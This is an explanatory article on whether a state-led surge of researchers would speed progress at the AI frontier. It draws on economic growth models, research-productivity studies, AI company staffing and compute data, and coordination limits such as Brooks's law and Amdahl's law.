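# Does mobilizing more researchers speed progress at the AI frontier?

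## What does it mean to mobilize researchers for frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of surpassing them. A handful of companies do most of that work, including the American-owned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The company with the most capable model changes often. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new high in November 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into a single scale.

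Mobilization is a deliberate, state-led increase in the number of people working on a research goal, with or without more money and equipment. Governments and commentators often propose it as a way to speed up frontier AI research or win a national race in it. The usual models are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon. Both the United States and China now have state programmes for AI. What more researchers could add depends on the work they would do.

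### How a frontier model improves

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose output depends on a huge number of adjustable values. During training, the network predicts the next word in a passage, and the training code measures how wrong the prediction was and shifts every value slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of words, the network can write, translate and answer questions. Developers then train it further on tasks with checkable results, such as fixing a faulty program, and reinforce whatever led to success.

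Developers can make the next model better by using more training compute, better data or new methods. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. More of it allows a larger network or longer training, and requires more money, chips and electricity.

Training data now includes much more than text from the web. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) reviewed the leading companies' careers pages. Anthropic was hiring people to build simulated environments where a model practises long tasks. OpenAI was hiring researchers to work on self-play and simulators as sources of practice, and xAI had 27 openings for work on human data.

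New methods change how the network computes or learns so that it achieves more with the same compute. Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If a new training method reaches last year's test score with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Extra researchers affect algorithmic efficiency most directly, because improving it takes new ideas, while a company can buy more chips without them.

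### From an idea to a large run

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics better if it trained on easy examples first. The researcher writes the code, trains one small model with the change and one without it, and compares their scores. Many ideas fail at this point. If the gain looks real, the team repeats the comparison at several larger sizes, because a gain in a small model can disappear in a large one. The team then tests the change together with others that have passed these tests, since improvements can interfere with each other.

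The change goes into a large run only after that. Such a run can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Engineers split the calculation across the chips, work around machines that fail and watch for signs that training has gone wrong. The finished model's weaknesses give researchers ideas for what to try next.

All the runs before the final training run of a released model use experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas. For example, a researcher might train forty small models to compare ways of ordering the training examples. Researchers without experimental compute can still have ideas, but they can't find out which ones work.

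AI systems now do part of this labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who contribute code faster and run more experiments because they keep coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) working throughout the day. The company says its systems can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up. Research effort therefore consists of people, experimental compute and AI systems doing research work, and a surge of researchers adds to the first of these.

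### Four things people call mobilization

Politicians and commentators use the word for at least four policies, which have different effects.

The most straightforward way to mobilize researchers is to hire more people. A government or company pays for new posts and fills them with graduates and other newcomers to the field, so the total number of AI researchers rises. The supply of newcomers limits the pace, and training a researcher takes years.

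Moving people from other fields also raises the total, and does so faster, because a physicist or mathematician already has years of research experience. They still have to learn AI research, though, and their old field loses them. Anthropic has recruited this way. In November 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had grown from about 300 to 950 people in under a year and had then deliberately slowed hiring to protect quality, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research service. He said it had focused on hiring senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn quickly. "Talent density beats talent mass," he said. His remark is a reason for caution about mass recruitment, but it is one executive's view of one company, and Anthropic has grown more than fivefold since.

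Gathering existing researchers into one project does not increase the world's total. Meta did this in 2025, when it set out to build a new AI team largely from its rivals' staff. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 publicly reported moves between seven leading AI companies from January 2025 to late August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, mostly in June and July 2025, and its recruits included all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office. Because the list relies on press reports, it leans towards well-known names. A state could gather people on a larger scale by merging its companies' research teams. This could end duplicated work and let teams share secrets, but it would also reduce the number of independent attempts at a problem.

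Giving the same researchers more compute can be a large intervention even though it adds no people, because the people who build frontier models probably use less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier team used another 15%, at a rough guess. The rest runs things like cloud services and the systems that recommend videos and posts. A government that can redirect chips could, in principle, give its researchers much more compute without waiting for new data centres. How much more depends on the country. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

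Only hiring and transfers from other fields count as mobilization under the definition above, because only they increase the number of people working on frontier AI. Real programmes mix all four, and announcements seldom make the mix clear. For example, a government that advertises a thousand new AI posts and fills them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind has gathered people who already worked on frontier AI.

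### How few people do this work

Epoch AI maintains a database of staff counts at frontier AI companies, drawn from company disclosures and press reports. Its earliest figure for OpenAI is 52 employees, in 2016. Most of the growth has come since the start of 2023.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| End of 2024 | – | about 940 |
| Latest figure | roughly 4,500 | about 5,300 |

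The 2023 figures come from The Information, a technology news outlet. Anthropic's later figures come from the registration filing for its stock-market listing, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) summarizes; the latest is for 30 September 2026. OpenAI's 4,500 is older and probably too low by now. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* reports that OpenAI planned to grow from that number to 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean hiring about 12 people a day. All these numbers are approximate. Epoch AI warns that companies' staff counts appear only sporadically and may be months old when reported.

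Anthropic's spending on compute has grown faster than its staff. It spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Its annualized compute spending therefore rose about ninetyfold, while its staff grew about eighteenfold. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. Some of that compute is used to serve customers, so the ratio of compute to personnel spending within the research teams may be different.

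A company with 5,300 employees has salespeople, lawyers, accountants and recruiters as well as researchers, and recent growth has leaned towards sales. When Denain and Hutcheson counted open positions in early March 2026, research made up 12% of them at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Many of the new jobs were technical but involved helping client companies use existing models rather than inventing better ones. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings overall and only about 50 for research.

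Multiplying 12% by 5,300 to get 640 is not a reliable way to count Anthropic's researchers, because job postings only show whom a company is looking for. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing can lead to ten hires, one or none. A company may also recruit its most senior researchers privately, without a listing. Job titles make the count even less certain, since an engineer who keeps a large training run going contributes to research without being called a researcher.

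Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. For a company with many other businesses, such as Google, Epoch AI counts the main AI division. Many of OpenAI's employees do support work, but the people who do that work for Google DeepMind may be employed elsewhere in Google and not be counted. The count may also miss some people who work on AI in other parts of Google.

Even with these uncertainties, the number of people involved is small by the standards of a state. OpenAI and Anthropic together had around 10,000 employees in all roles on the latest figures. A government that found 5,000 additional AI researchers would match the size of Anthropic's entire staff, so a modest programme could multiply the number of people doing frontier research. The effect on the pace of progress is a separate question. Economists express such an effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one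 quantity that follows a 1% change in another. If 10% more researchers raised the pace of discovery by 5%, the elasticity would be 0.5. This elasticity is the central number in the formula that economists use to link researchers to progress.

### Sooner, and who leads

Advocates of mobilization usually promise that advanced AI will arrive sooner and that their own country will have it first, but a programme can achieve either without the other.

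A timeline is the date when people expect AI to reach a stated level of capability. OpenAI, for instance, is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a surge of researchers got that system built in December 2027 instead, the surge would have shortened the timeline by three months.

A lead is the time by which one country's or company's best AI is ahead of another's. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai that anyone can download, did as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models had done six to seven months earlier. That lead may be longer or shorter on other tests.

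A surge of researchers brings AI sooner if a given capability arrives earlier than it would have without the surge. Comparing the years before and after a programme can't establish this, because frontier AI was already advancing quickly and the companies were already hiring. Anthropic's staff grew 5.6 times in the 21 months to September 2026 in the ordinary course of business, and that growth could have been mistaken for the effect of a national programme launched at the start of 2025. A programme should be credited only with researchers who would otherwise have been doing something else, and only with discoveries that the companies would not have made anyway with their growing stock of chips and AI agents.

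Measuring how mobilization changes a country's lead requires making the same comparison for both countries, including the rival's reaction. Suppose country A would reach some capability in January 2029 and country B in August 2029, a lead of seven months. A mobilizes researchers and reaches it in October 2028 instead. If nothing changes in B, the lead grows to ten months. But A's new methods may reach B through published papers, departing staff or downloadable models. If they save B three months as well, both countries reach the capability sooner and the lead is still seven months. B might also respond by mobilizing its own researchers and gain five months, which would shrink A's lead to five. If A had instead hired away some of B's best people but gained little from them in its own research, it could have lengthened its lead without the technology arriving any sooner.

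## How much faster does research go when more people do it?

Economists usually answer this question with a formula from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of discovery = θ × A^φ × L^λ

The rate of discovery is how much knowledge a field adds in a year, A is the stock of knowledge it already has, and L is the number of researchers. θ (theta) is a constant that covers whatever else affects the pace, and it cancels out when only the number of researchers changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to AI, with A as algorithmic efficiency.

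λ (lambda), the parallel exponent, is the elasticity of the pace of discovery with respect to the number of researchers. At 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. Below 1, each addition helps less than the one before, for example because two teams solve the same problem without knowing it.

φ (phi), the difficulty parameter, measures how past discoveries affect the next one. If φ is above 0, existing knowledge makes new discoveries come faster, as when a better programming tool speeds up every later experiment. If φ is below 0, researchers have already made the easy discoveries and each new one takes more work.

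On the first day of a surge the stock of knowledge has not yet changed, so λ alone decides how much faster discoveries come.

| λ | Pace with twice the researchers | Pace with ten times the researchers | Researchers needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | 4 times as many |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 5.6 times | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 2 times as many |

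The boost to a field's growth rate then fades. Suppose a field's knowledge stands at 100 points and its 1,000 researchers add 20 points a year. Let φ be 0, so that past discoveries neither help nor hinder, and let λ be 0.5. If a government doubles the number of researchers to 2,000, they add 28 points a year, and growth rises from 20% to 28%. As the total grows, 28 points becomes a smaller share of it. About a year and a half later, the field reaches 141 points and growth is back at 20%, even though all 2,000 researchers are still at work. Without the surge, growth would have fallen to about 15% by then. The surge also leaves a lasting gain, because the field reaches 200 points in three and a half years instead of five.

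Something similar happens whenever φ is below 1. Dividing the formula by A gives the percentage growth of knowledge, θ × A^(φ−1) × L^λ. The exponent on A is then negative, so growth slows as knowledge accumulates, and only a growing number of researchers can keep it steady. When growth is steady, the model gives a simple relation:

growth of knowledge = growth in researchers × λ ÷ (1 − φ)

If φ were exactly 1, a single surge would raise the growth rate permanently. If it were above 1, progress would speed up even with no new researchers.

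### Eighteen times the research effort

The best-known evidence on φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). In many growth models, a constant number of researchers keeps a technology improving by a constant percentage each year. To test this assumption, Bloom and colleagues divided a technology's yearly percentage improvement by the number of researchers working on it. They called the result research productivity, which would stay level if the assumption were right.

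Bloom and colleagues seldom had a direct count of researchers, so they divided research spending by the average pay of male university graduates, as the 2017 working-paper version explains. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. A researcher who earns half as much as another counts for half as much, which roughly adjusts for ability. Spending on laboratories and machines is also included, so the "effective number of researchers" measures total research effort rather than headcount.

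"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law as its main example. This is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35% a year, and that pace held steady for more than four decades. The paper adds up the relevant research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its old level. Depending on which spending counts as chip research, the fall ranges from a factor of 8 on the narrowest industry-wide measure to a factor of 26 on the broadest.

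They found declines almost everywhere else they looked. The values of φ below follow from their estimates, assuming λ is 1. They did not estimate the equivalent figure for medicine, where they measured progress by new drugs or years of life saved instead of percentage growth.

| | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | φ if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | −2.4 |
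| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.8 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | −6.2 |
| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | −5.8 |
| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | 1.9 |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | – |
| Breast cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −10.1% | – |
| Listed US companies, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | −0.1 |

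Across the whole US economy, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same pace. But research productivity rose for cotton on the broader measure, and at about 12% of the 469 companies that Bloom and colleagues followed for three decades. In cancer research, it rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before declining, which suggests that discoveries in a field can get easier before they get harder. That possibility matters for frontier AI because the field is young.

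Chips have one of the highest values of φ in the table, even though their research productivity fell faster than that of the economy as a whole. Research productivity can fall fast simply because a field is moving through its discoveries quickly. Chip density grew 35% a year while research productivity fell 7%, a fall of only a fifth of a point for each percentage point of progress. In the wider economy, productivity fell more than three points for each point of progress. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the chip industry kept adding researchers because better chips were so valuable. A steep decline in output per researcher is therefore a poor guide to whether adding researchers was worthwhile.

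### Is exponential growth the right standard?

In the blog post *Must-Read*, the economist DeLong (2017) objected to the standard that Bloom and colleagues used. By his count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. He saw no reason to be surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million takes 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling did. (The figure of 25 comes from an early draft by Bloom and colleagues and later became 18.) On his numbers, each researcher in 2017 was adding over a million times as much density as one in the early 1970s. Whether productivity fell or rose sharply depends on whether one measures progress in percentages or in absolute amounts.

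Bloom and colleagues accept much of this, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their result is still evidence against growth models in which a fixed number of researchers produces steady percentage growth. Percentage growth is also the more useful measure for AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Each doubling of compute has therefore added about the same number of points. If better methods work like extra compute, steady gains on the index require steady percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency.

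The chip data may also reflect Intel becoming worse at research while ideas stayed just as easy to find. The blog Nintil reworked the figures and found that Intel dominated the industry's research spending. For Intel alone, research productivity fell by a factor of 347 on Bloom and colleagues' narrow measure. Its rival AMD increased research spending 2.4-fold from 1996 to 2015, compared with Intel's 6.7-fold increase, and then improved its processors much faster than Intel did.

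Nintil then tested this by leaving out Intel and counting only TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes chips for other companies, and the firms that supply chip-making equipment. Their research effort rose 8.1-fold between 1995 and 2015, and adjusting for general inflation instead of graduate pay gave almost the same answer. The original result held, but Nintil rejected the pessimistic interpretation of it. It suggested that steady progress from exponentially growing effort may be how science has always worked, and that the models that predicted otherwise may have been wrong.

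Institutions could also account for part of the decline. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) names politicized research and rigid hierarchies as possible but understudied causes. If they are responsible, φ is higher than the productivity figures imply, and a well-run programme could do better than the historical average. The choice of output measure also matters. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five measures of research productivity that do not move together, and notes that publications per researcher have risen sharply. Crop yields and chip density are better evidence than paper counts, since a paper can add to the count without improving anything.

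### A long decline says little about a sudden surge

The 18-fold figure describes what happened over 43 years as the industry used up its easier discoveries, an effect that φ represents. The immediate effect of adding researchers depends on λ, and the same history fits very different values of λ. The figure therefore doesn't show that more researchers would achieve little, though people often cite it as proof of that.

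In the chip industry, density grew 35% a year and research effort grew about 7%, so by the steady-growth relation above, λ ÷ (1 − φ) must be about 5. If λ is 1 and φ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers would double the pace of discovery at once. A λ of 0.5 and a φ of 0.9 give the same ratio, but the pace would then rise by only about 41%. Researchers therefore cannot estimate λ from long-run growth figures alone. They need to see what happens when research effort changes suddenly, or when it changes in one field and not in a similar one.

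The ratio does determine the long-run gain. In the model, if research effort doubles once and then grows as it would have anyway, knowledge eventually settles at 2^(λ ÷ (1 − φ)) times the level it would otherwise have had. λ governs how much of that gain comes early, which is the part a government in a race mostly cares about.

### What is known about λ

There is little direct evidence on λ. In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1998), Jones and Williams approached the problem through the economic return on research, which earlier studies had put at between 30% and over 100%, according to their 1997 draft. They used a growth model to show that such estimates understate the true benefit to society, and concluded that the best level of research spending was at least two to four times the actual level.

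That is good evidence that an economy can usefully employ many more researchers, but it doesn't measure λ. If each discovery is valuable enough, doubling the number of researchers can be worth the cost even if research goes only 1.41 times as fast. The calculation also concerns how much a whole economy should invest over the long run, whereas a mobilization for frontier AI would concentrate people in one field within a few years.

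Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 in their main calculations and repeated them at 0.75, and research productivity still fell. They wrote that there was no consensus on the value, and one paper they cite allows for a λ above 1 because researchers can help one another. They also expected λ to be lower in the short run than in the long run, because doubling research within a year would cause more duplication and use up more of the most talented recruits than doubling it over many years.

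Theory gives another reason to expect a value below 1. In a mathematical model from *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), researchers can either innovate or catch up with what others have found. As the community grows, its frontier moves faster, so each researcher has to spend more time catching up. Adding people still speeds up progress, but by less and less. This result follows from the model's assumptions and does not give an estimate for AI.

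The values 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are therefore assumptions to test a plan with, not measurements of AI research. The lower end seems more plausible for a sudden surge in researchers, for the reasons Bloom and colleagues give.

### More researchers, or less able ones?

Some of the apparent decline in research productivity may come from a change in who becomes a researcher. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) note in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that the share of the American workforce in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people were already researchers, this expansion must have drawn in less able ones.

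Ekerdt and Wu tested the idea with earnings data from the US census and a national survey of graduates, using pay as a sign of ability. People who left research for other work had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to choosing other work are less able than average. From this pay gap and the growing spread of earnings, they estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The main cause was the expansion of university education, which widened the pool of potential researchers.

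This finding raises the estimate of φ. Earlier work had treated the whole fall in research productivity as evidence that ideas were getting harder to find. When Ekerdt and Wu separate out the fall in ability, long-run growth in their model is 1.85 times as high, which means that 1 − φ is about 46% smaller. The drag from harder ideas is roughly half as strong as it had seemed. The pay adjustment that Bloom and colleagues used should already capture some of the change in ability, but they acknowledge that the growth in university attendance could distort it. The 49% figure also assumes that pay reflects research ability, and brilliant researchers don't always earn more than mediocre ones.

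The finding improves the long-run outlook for research, because the effect of falling ability ends once research stops taking a larger share of the workforce. But it worsens the outlook for a national surge, which raises that share quickly. Suppose a government doubles the number of AI researchers and the newcomers are half as productive as the existing staff. Effective research labour then grows by a factor of 1.5, and with a λ of 0.75 the pace of discovery rises by a factor of 1.36 instead of 1.68. Recruiting physicists and mathematicians as able as current AI researchers could avoid most of this loss once they have learned the field.

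### The return to research effort in AI

The same reasoning applies to algorithmic efficiency. If both research effort and efficiency have grown steadily, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives λ ÷ (1 − φ), which Cunningham and colleagues call the return to research. A return of 1 means efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

Cunningham and colleagues collect widely varying estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The standard estimate for pretraining, the initial phase of next-word prediction, is a factor of 3 a year. Estimates for the whole process of building a model are factors of 3.5 and 10 a year. A study that accounts for model size estimates that pretraining efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models and 1.5 for small ones. The training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor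 of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5 a year.

Much of the gap comes from what each estimate includes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies the figure of 3 times a year for training by another 3, which is Anthropic's informal estimate of the gain from improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompting and tool use. The result is 9 times a year, close to the highest estimate.

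Research effort has grown quickly too. Total staff at the leading companies has grown by a factor of 2 to 3 a year, and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3. The return depends heavily on the figures chosen. The calculation uses logarithms because both quantities grow by a multiple each year, not a fixed amount.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return if effort doubles each year | Return if effort triples each year |
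|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so they use a return of 1. They describe this as part of a very rough calibration.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, reaches a similar range with older data in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Its figures are the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. When research grows steadily, the accumulated total grows as fast as the yearly amount, so the two measures are comparable. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited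 resources) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

Forethought's best guess for the return in AI software is 1 to 4. This is higher than the figure for image recognition because it allows for new capabilities and for improvements made after training, each of which might double the estimate. These adjustments are based more on judgement than on measurement. The estimates for AI are well above the return for the US economy, which is about 0.3 on Bloom and colleagues' figures, and mostly below the return for chips, which is 5. Ideas in AI have probably become harder to find, but much more slowly than in the economy as a whole.

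### People and compute grew together

The return of 1 or 2 is to research effort as a whole, not to researchers alone, so it is less encouraging for mobilization than it sounds. Cunningham and colleagues combine people, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI research assistants into one measure of effort. They weight each input's growth by its share of research spending, reasoning that a company buying its inputs sensibly will spend most on those that contribute most. Nobody outside the companies knows these shares.

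The missing shares hardly affect the estimate of the return, because staff and chips have grown at similar rates, but they greatly affect how much adding people alone would increase total effort. Suppose staff triples each year, chips grow 3.3-fold, and the AI assistants' share is too small to matter. Total effort then grows 3.0-fold a year if people account for 90% of research spending and 3.3-fold if they account for 10%, so the two cases would look almost the same in the historical record. But doubling the number of people, with no extra compute, would multiply total effort by 1.87 in the first case and only 1.07 in the second.

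Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model, which is the closest thing to a measured share. With that share, doubling the staff would multiply research effort by 1.26. It would multiply the pace of discovery by 1.26 if λ is 1 and by 1.12 if λ is 0.5. These gains are much smaller than in the simple model, where people are the only input and the corresponding figures are 2 and 1.41. They could shrink further if researchers run short of compute for their experiments.

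Compute may also have helped produce the efficiency gains. Forethought points out that as chips multiplied, researchers could look for methods that work only at scales nobody had tried, and could make the easiest discoveries at each new scale. With a fixed amount of hardware, those opportunities would run out, so Forethought lowers its best guess for the return from 1–4 to 0.5–2 when compute stays constant. The finding that efficiency has improved faster for large models than for small ones fits this explanation, although it may only show that companies looked for methods suited to the large models they planned to build.

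The growing use of AI in research makes the old ratio even harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Staff counts exclude this labour, so using them for 2026 would credit people with work that AI systems did.

Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the effects of research labour and experimental compute. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of each, then compare their progress. This would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

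## Why can the work not simply be divided among more people?

A λ below 1 means that some of the added effort is lost, because new researchers repeat work that others are already doing, take up their colleagues' time and wait for experiments that nobody can speed up.

### Two teams, one discovery

If two companies each spend three months finding the same way to keep large training runs stable, the field has spent six months of team time on one discovery. A second identical factory would have doubled the output of cars, but Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that ideas work differently. Once a method has been described, a second copy of the description is worth almost nothing. The repeated work may confirm the result, and it helps the second company if the first keeps its method secret, but it hardly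 advances the frontier.

Duplication gets worse as more teams join a field. If each team picks one of 20 equally promising ideas at random, without knowing what the others have picked, 10 teams will test 8.0 different ideas on average, 20 teams 12.8 and 40 teams 17.4. The first doubling raises the number of ideas tested by 60%, and the second by only 36%. Real teams' choices may overlap even more than random picks would, because the teams read the same papers and compete on the same tests.

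Recruits who think differently from one another duplicate less of each other's work. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks this severely limits today's AI systems as researchers, because copies of one model share the same biases. *Athanor* (2026) describes four AI agents that trained a small language model with little human help. Once the agents could run experiments smoothly, their clearest limitation was a lack of diversity in their ideas. A government that recruits physicists and biologists may therefore get less duplication than one that hires the same number of people from a single graduate programme.

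### Brooks's law

Researchers can avoid duplication by telling each other what they are doing, but that takes time too. Brooks (1975) gave the classic account of this problem in software in *The Mythical Man-Month*, drawing on his experience of managing OS/360, an operating system for IBM's computers. He argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can split a task without having to communicate, as in picking cotton. If everyone on a project has to coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n−1)/2 pairs. Growing from 10 people to 50 therefore raises the number of pairs from 45 to 1,225, about 27 times as many.

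Newcomers also need training. In Brooks's example, three programmers have four months for a job that should take 12 person-months. The first quarter of the job takes two months instead of one, leaving nine person-months of work and two months to do it. The manager adds two people. One of the original programmers spends the third month training them, so only the other two make progress. At the end of that month, at least seven person-months of work remain for five people, who must also divide the job up again and test it for longer. They finish about as late as the original three would have alone.

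Brooks generalized from such cases in what is now called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called this an outrageous oversimplification, and it applies to projects near their deadline. If a large training run keeps failing a month before a model is due, adding fifty physicists who have never seen the code will only slow down the engineers. A five-year national programme has time to make up the months it spends training newcomers, although it should expect its best researchers to do less research at the start.

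Managers can cut the number of links by dividing a project among teams that need little contact with each other. Fifty people in five teams of ten, with one link between each pair of teams, have 235 links instead of 1,225. Brooks concluded that the number of independent subtasks sets the maximum number of people a project can use. He also thought that very small teams were too slow for very large projects. OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years. Ten programmers would have needed ten years for it even if they were seven times as productive as average and working in a small team multiplied their productivity by another seven.

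Some AI research is easy to divide. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used an agent to improve the training of a small language model. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 whose benefits added up. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Twenty people could have found those changes separately. Redesigning a frontier model's network is harder to divide, because each change affects the software that spreads the calculation across thousands of chips.

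### Keeping up with everyone else

Catching up with colleagues takes time even for researchers who never work together. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* models knowledge as a ladder, with each researcher on a rung. About once per period, a researcher either innovates by climbing one rung or catches up by copying a colleague who stands higher. In the most favourable version, everyone can see who is ahead. The researchers on the top rung innovate, and all the others copy them.

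In a community of 100 people, one person is on the top rung just after a discovery, so the chance that the next action brings another discovery is 1%. If it doesn't, someone else joins the top rung and the chance rises to 2%, then 3%, and so on. On average, the next discovery comes after about 12 actions. The community performs 100 actions per period, so it makes about eight discoveries and spends the other 92 actions catching up.

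A community of N researchers makes discoveries at a pace of approximately √(2N/π). This pace grows with the square root of N (a λ of 0.5), so 100 times as many researchers make discoveries only ten times as fast. In a community of 10,000, less than 1% of all actions are discoveries.

Adding researchers helps less if nobody knows who is ahead, because they then copy colleagues at random and often learn nothing new. If they spend half their time innovating, two researchers climb 0.72 rungs per period and a community of any size climbs at most 1.36, so beyond a certain size extra people add almost nothing. Real fields lie between these extremes, and secrecy between companies pushes frontier AI towards the worse one. A state could push it the other way by making research teams share a record of their experiments.

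The model treats knowledge as a single sequence, which probably makes it too pessimistic. Its creators think knowledge branches like a tree. A specialist in training data doesn't need to follow every advance in chip software, so researchers who spread across branches have less to catch up on.

### Too many papers to read

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for signs of overload in 90.6 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations between them. They expected large numbers of new papers to entrench established work, because overloaded readers would fall back on papers they already know and new ideas would arrive too fast for any one of them to hold the field's attention long enough to spread.

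One measure is the disruption index, which is positive for a paper if more later papers cite it without the work it built on than cite both. The estimates show how the pattern changes with the size of a field.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers with a positive disruption index | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share of papers that rank among the most disruptive 5% overall | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
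| Correlation between the rankings of the 50 most-cited papers in one year and the next | 0.25 | – | 0.74 |

In large fields, the same papers remain the most cited year after year. Chu and Evans estimate that in a field with 1,000 papers a year, a paper that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to get there, compared with less than a year in a field with 100,000. Papers in the largest fields seem to succeed quickly or not at all, which is bad for ideas whose value emerges slowly.

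A field's age could explain part of this, since a field may settle on its central ideas as it grows. Chu and Evans found that size still mattered after they accounted for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other causes. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. The most-cited paper in molecular biology was published in 1976 and has ranked first since 1982, yet Chu and Evans themselves say that nobody would call the field stagnant.

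Artificial intelligence is one of the ten large subjects that Chu and Evans plot separately, but frontier AI companies are better protected from the slowdown than most fields are. In the blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)*, the physicist Stephen Hsu (2021) found the hypothesis plausible but made an exception for tools that a small laboratory can easily check. He gave deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, as an example. If a new training method beats the old one on a benchmark, a company can adopt it within weeks, whether or not anyone cites it.

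Benchmarks protect only ideas that score well early. A method that needs years of refinement, or that works only in very large models, may look like a failure in its first small test. Benchmarks can also increase duplication by leading everyone to pursue the same score. Chu and Evans's findings are therefore a stronger warning about university posts, where careers depend on publications, than about hiring inside companies.

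### Waiting for results

Some steps must happen in order. If a training run lasts six weeks and its result determines the next experiment, a team twice the size still waits six weeks. Computer scientists describe this limit with Amdahl's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to work that people do with AI. If a share s of a project is sequential and the rest divides perfectly, n times as many workers speed it up by a factor of 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n).

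Suppose a research project takes ten months, four of them spent on runs that must be done one after another. The table compares this project with a field where λ is always 0.5.

| Researchers | Speed of the project with 40% sequential work | Speed if λ is always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.43 times | 1.41 times |
| 10 times as many | 2.2 times | 3.2 times |
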